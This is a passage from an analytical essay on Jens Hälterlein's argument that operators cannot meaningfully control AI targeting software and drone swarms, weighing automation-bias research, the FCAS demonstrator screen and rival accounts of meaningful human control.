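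General Ansgar Rieks of the German air force also defended the project in a 2022 newspaper article, written with Koch and another co-author. They argued that the term "autonomous weapon systems" is misleading because it suggests that machines define and attack targets without any human intervention. Hälterlein agrees that people take part at many levels, long before anyone presses a button. But he considers the idea of an autonomous human operator equally misleading, because machines and algorithms also contribute to the operator's decisions.

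There is also a practical case for the working group. Engineers can change a design most easily early on, which is the reason Hälterlein gives for studying FCAS before it exists. If the partners are going to build the system anyway, better explanations on the screen and more sceptical operators could prevent some wrongful attacks. Hälterlein shows that such measures are insufficient, but not that they are useless. He would answer that they also make the weapons easier to justify.

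### Binding law or a ban

Hälterlein ends the chapter by using Koch's principles to argue against the project. He suggests that perhaps a soldier who takes *Innere Führung* seriously should refuse to press either "Confirm" or "Reject", and a responsible engineer should refuse to develop military technology. He doubts that such refusals would stop these weapons worldwide, so he turns to the law and writes that future rules should not replace explicit prohibitions and control with individual responsibility and ethical language.

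In Hälterlein's account, campaigners demanded a ban or meaningful human control, and armed forces responded with voluntary principles for "responsible AI". The US Department of Defense adopted its principles in 2020, NATO published a strategy in 2021, and the Dutch government issued an international "call to action" in 2023. Hälterlein regards these commitments as an unintended consequence of the criticism. He has also made his case to a wider public, in articles for the online magazine Telepolis and the antimilitarist journal of the group IMI. Paderborn University lists among his publications a 2025 piece on the news site Netzpolitik, headlined with a call for more critical debate and more involvement by civil society.

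In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, the German political scientist Frank Sauer argues that Germany needs a national guideline on autonomy in weapons, a measure between a treaty and voluntary ethics. He considers such autonomy neither new nor a problem in itself, and expects no military disadvantage from regulating it. Germany could adopt a guideline without waiting for other countries, but Hälterlein would probably object that a government can also drop its own guideline without consulting them. He counts states' voluntary commitments among the ineffective forms of soft law.

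When he wrote the chapter, Hälterlein regarded the expert negotiations under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a failure. The talks began in 2014 and work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In 2019 they produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The United States has preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Any text the talks produce could therefore be the soft law he warned about.

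Even a binding treaty might not cover the system he criticises most. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action would not apply to targeting software whose suggestions a crew member has to confirm. Negotiators would also need rules for software that advises people, such as how much an operator must be able to check and how much time they must have. Hälterlein calls for binding law in the chapter but does not propose such rules.

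## Why does he think operators cannot meaningfully control AI weapons?

Hälterlein thinks that software shapes what operators see and how they judge it, and that checking it properly takes more time and knowledge than they have. He and Weber argued this in their 2024 article, based mostly on one screen of a prototype. In his 2025 article on drone swarms, he adds that even the designers of some weapons cannot fully predict what those weapons will do.

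The 2024 article begins with the claim that autonomy belongs to the human-machine assemblage as a whole, not to the operator or the weapon. An operator judges images that software has already selected and labelled. The software depends on the engineers who chose its data and the technicians who update it, and calling the weapon "autonomous" hides their work.

This describes modern targeting well, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Drivers also depend on instruments and engineers' decisions, yet they steer the car and are liable if they run someone over. In practice, control depends on whether a particular arrangement lets the operator notice a mistake in time to stop it. The argument therefore relies heavily on the example the two authors chose.

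### What an operator can check

Their example is the screen of the Ethical AI Demonstrator, the simulation made for the Future Combat Air System. In the scenario they examine, drones with sensors look for enemy air defences that the air force wants to destroy. The screen shows the vehicle scored at 83 percent, with red squares around its "cannon" and "radar", and a second vehicle scored at 79 percent. Green ticks appear beside the abbreviations for rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can click buttons to check each result.

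Here, operators must either trust the system blindly or lose speed by checking it. Hälterlein and Weber see no reason to think that the system makes fewer errors than other weapons of its kind, so trust would be unjustified. In a hypothetical case where each check takes 20 seconds, checking two vehicles would take 40 seconds, but checking 60 would take 20 minutes.

An operator could also check only some identifications, such as the doubtful ones or those of vehicles close to houses. Hälterlein and Weber say little about this option. Selective checking would save time, but it works only if the operator can tell which identifications are doubtful, and the most obvious clue on the screen is the software's own score.

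How useful such a score is depends on testing. If 83 percent is accurate, about one in six identifications with that score is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software has identified both vehicles correctly would be about 66 percent (0.83 × 0.79). In his chapter for *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), Hälterlein calls such figures "pseudo-objectivity" because a precise number can be just as wrong as a plain label. He is right about untested scores. But engineers can compare scores with results, and an operator could use a tested score to judge how much doubt is reasonable, which the word "target" alone would not allow.

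The software also doesn't fully explain its classifications. The red squares show which parts of the picture are important to the result, but not why the software classifies one of them as a radar, or why a cannon and a radar together identify the vehicle as a Russian SA-22 rather than another military vehicle. A full explanation would have to cover the data and the methods of calculation. Hälterlein and Weber doubt that soldiers could follow it, since even specialists struggle to understand neural networks.

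This sets a very high standard for understanding. People can't explain in detail how they recognise a vehicle either. An officer who relies on a human scout needs a rough idea of how often the scout is wrong, and preferably a second source, but doesn't need to know how the scout's eyesight works. The tick for signals intelligence might be that second source, if it means that someone has intercepted transmissions typical of this vehicle. The objection is much more serious when the image is too poor for a person to judge and all the other evidence has passed through the same software.

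The scenario is also easy because only two vehicles are in view. A busy street might have dozens, some civilian and some belonging to friendly forces. The software would then have to preselect vehicles using a decision threshold, as in facial recognition, and highlight only those above it for the operator. Someone else would have made part of the decision before the operator looked at the screen. Hälterlein and Weber expect even greater difficulty when the targets are people, because telling whether someone is a combatant requires a deeper understanding of the situation.

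### Why a second look may not help

Even operators who have time to check the software's advice may not do it well, because automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice and might attack a harmless vehicle that the software has marked. In an error of omission, the user misses something the software has not marked, such as a real missile launcher. A low threshold for marking targets makes errors of commission more likely, and a high threshold makes errors of omission more likely.

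Hälterlein and Weber cite a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed about 40 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3 percent. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about two thirds of the time, even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

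Their other main source is a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found automation bias in both beginners and experts. They also found it in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator may not prevent it. They concluded that training and instructions to verify the system's advice do not prevent it either.

This research supports the worry about operators, but not the article's claim that users rarely question such systems and even tend to think them infallible. The students rejected about a third of the wrong advice, and they were not soldiers making life-or-death decisions. Newer evidence suggests that the bias also depends on experience. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined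 to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Well-informed crews may do better than Hälterlein expects, although this experiment didn't test people in combat either.

He and Weber use the American Patriot air-defence system as a wartime example. In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied planes, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both the article and the chapter date this to 2004, but it happened in March and April 2003, an error that doesn't affect the argument.

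Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, contrasts the Patriot missile system with Aegis, a naval system. Aegis crews must insert a physical key before a missile can be fired, and their commanders write rules for each new mission that limit how the system may operate. Patriot operators choose between several preprogrammed modes on a display, which leaves them much less room to adapt the weapon to the mission. Designers can evidently give operators more or less control, so a weakness in one interface doesn't prove that every interface has it.

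Hälterlein and Weber took the Patriot case from the engineer Mary Cummings, who draws nearly the opposite conclusion from human error. Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that Cummings argued in 2019 that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that machines already outperform them at various tasks. Cummings therefore wants authorities to certify weapons that do a task well enough, instead of insisting on human control.

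Deciding between these views would require knowing how often crews with the software, crews without it and the software alone attack the wrong target under the same conditions. Hälterlein and Weber offer no such comparison. In the 1999 experiment, the students without an aid did much better, but only on events where the aid had failed, so the figures don't show whether an aid does more harm than good overall. Unaided crews also misidentify targets. Hälterlein and Weber also think it inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for errors that the data, the threshold and the display helped to produce, and this objection about fairness would still apply if such errors became rarer.

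The article ends with the very broad conclusion that meaningful control would require giving up the speed of automation, and that even then it does not seem feasible. In the 2025 chapter, Hälterlein concedes that simple situations might be an exception, which is easier to defend. A still image from a demonstrator can show what its designers assumed about operators, but not how long a check takes, what appears after an operator clicks "Investigate", or how a trained crew would use that information.

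### Swarms and the "edge of chaos"

Hälterlein's swarm article discusses weapons for which better explanations on a screen would help much less. Each drone in a robotic swarm follows fairly simple rules and reacts to its neighbours and surroundings. The group's behaviour emerges from these interactions, without a central controller.

In the best-known test, in 2016, the US Department of Defense released 103 small Perdix drones. Commanders instructed the group, not individual drones. According to the department, the drones decided together when they had finished one task and moved on to the next. A few appeared to crash, and the others rearranged themselves to cover the gap. The department wanted to increase the number to 1,000.

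The drones in a swarm keep reacting to one another, which lets the swarm close a gap but also makes it hard to predict, because a small local change can have a disproportionate effect on the group. The same simulated mission may end very differently if the swarm starts from a slightly different state. In the field, wind, faulty hardware or an enemy's actions add to the uncertainty. Nobody can fully foresee the effects of an operator's correction either. Hälterlein therefore doubts that either a supervisor who can abort the mission or rules set in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks.

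Military planners have responded by changing what they mean by control. Under "mission command", a person sets the goal and the swarm works out the details. OFFSET, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let small infantry units work with up to 250 robots. The commander would choose from a playbook of tactics, each built from simple behaviours that engineers can turn into algorithms. Information would flow both ways.

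Hälterlein describes commanding a swarm as governing at the "edge of chaos", a term from the study of complex systems for a state between rigid order and disorder, where a system is supposed to adapt best. A commander who intervenes too much destroys the swarm's ability to organise itself, or even causes the behaviour the intervention was meant to prevent. One who intervenes too little may let the swarm attack the wrong people. John Schmitt, a major who led the revision of the US Marine Corps' command doctrine in the 1990s, had already applied this idea to human troops, saying that command should keep an organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'".

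Hälterlein concludes that the dangers multiply if people look only at the human's capacity for control or only at the machine's autonomy. Suppose a drone swarm kills civilians. A lawyer could find that a commander approved the mission, and an engineer could find that each drone followed its rules, but both would miss the fault if it lay in how the commander's instruction, the drones' rules and the situation combined. Hälterlein wants the law to deal with this combined form of control, and he explicitly rejects the view that states should accept unlawful swarm behaviour.

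His argument applies mainly to swarms without a leader, and he says he uses "swarm" almost exclusively for these. Verbruggen also includes swarms with a central planner. Their behaviour is easier to plan in advance, but they are slower to pass on commands and can fail if they lose the leader. Leaderless swarms cope better with losses and jamming but are less predictable. Armed forces can therefore gain some predictability by giving up robustness. Hälterlein's focus on self-organisation makes this option easy to overlook.

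There is also little evidence of how armed swarms behave. The Perdix test showed that drones can regroup, a much simpler task than choosing targets among civilians. Hälterlein mentions that Israel used a swarm against Hamas in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information, and that the German company Helsing says its HX-2 attack drones can form swarms. He warns against taking such claims by armed forces and manufacturers at face value.

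### Can meaningful control be rescued?

Several scholars accept much of this criticism but still think meaningful human control can work. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the idea almost an empty box in 2019, then tried to give it content two years later. They argue that people must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, must remain accountable under criminal law, and must make the moral decision to kill. How much control this requires depends on the weapon, its task and its surroundings.

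| Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By international agreement, for example against targets chosen during planning or in areas without civilians |
| Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | By international agreement, only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
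| Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Almost never |

The Ethical AI Demonstrator seems closest to the third row. Under this scheme, an air force could perhaps use it against air defences in an empty desert but not on a busy street, which roughly matches Hälterlein's concession about simple situations. Swarming is also a reason for more human control under the scheme. But the scheme does not solve his problem with explanation, because Amoroso and Tamburrini also require that operators receive reasons they can understand.

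Others think the debate pays too much attention to the operator. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes a pilot who flies through cloud and drops satellite-guided bombs on coordinates planners supplied. The pilot never sees the target, and the onboard computer suggests when to release them. Specialists have already identified the target and estimated the harm to civilians, so control lies largely with the organisation. The philosopher Steven Umbrello adds that engineers must design a weapon to respond to its commanders' reasons, and that someone who understands it must be answerable for what it does. If both conditions hold, Umbrello sees no problem in principle with full autonomy.

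Calvert, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, extends this approach to autonomous systems in general, including cars and surgical robots. Users control the machine from close by, while designers, regulators and society control it from further away, through software updates, training and law. All of them should make corrections based on operating experience.

Like Hälterlein's assemblages, these proposals spread the capacity to act over many people and devices. They present this as a way to organise control, but he sees it as a reason to doubt that anyone has control. His doubt is justified where a wrong decision must be corrected before the next software update. Calvert's framework can help an air force find out who should have tested the targeting software, but it contains no evidence that an operator could recognise a false target in the few seconds available. Umbrello also admits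 that military planning may not provide enough control over ground robots in rapidly changing situations.

The philosopher Wood (2026) doesn't reply to Hälterlein directly but disagrees with him about autonomous weapons. Wood argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon even if they cannot intervene after launch, provided they understand it and limit its use beforehand. For example, an anti-tank weapon might distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. The commander could also restrict where it operates, for how long, and what kinds of target it attacks. Wood says such a weapon extends its user's will even though mistakes are possible, as they are when a soldier throws a grenade into a building.

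Wood thinks AI that advises people is often more worrying. If the machine gives its recommendation first and the human defers to it, the human has handed over the decision and is no longer in meaningful control, even if they still press the button. Wood regards decision-support software as the typical case, although good design and training can prevent this. Wood and Hälterlein therefore largely agree about screens like the demonstrator's.

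Hälterlein and Wood would disagree about swarms. Wood thinks a weapon with unpredictable effects may be unlawful, because its users cannot direct it at military targets alone. But Wood thinks the users still control the weapon when they decide where, when and how to release it. Hälterlein thinks control requires more than a careful release. On Wood's view, a commander who confines a swarm to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes has meaningful control over it, whatever the drones do there. Hälterlein could accept that these limits reduce the danger and still deny that the commander controls the attack.
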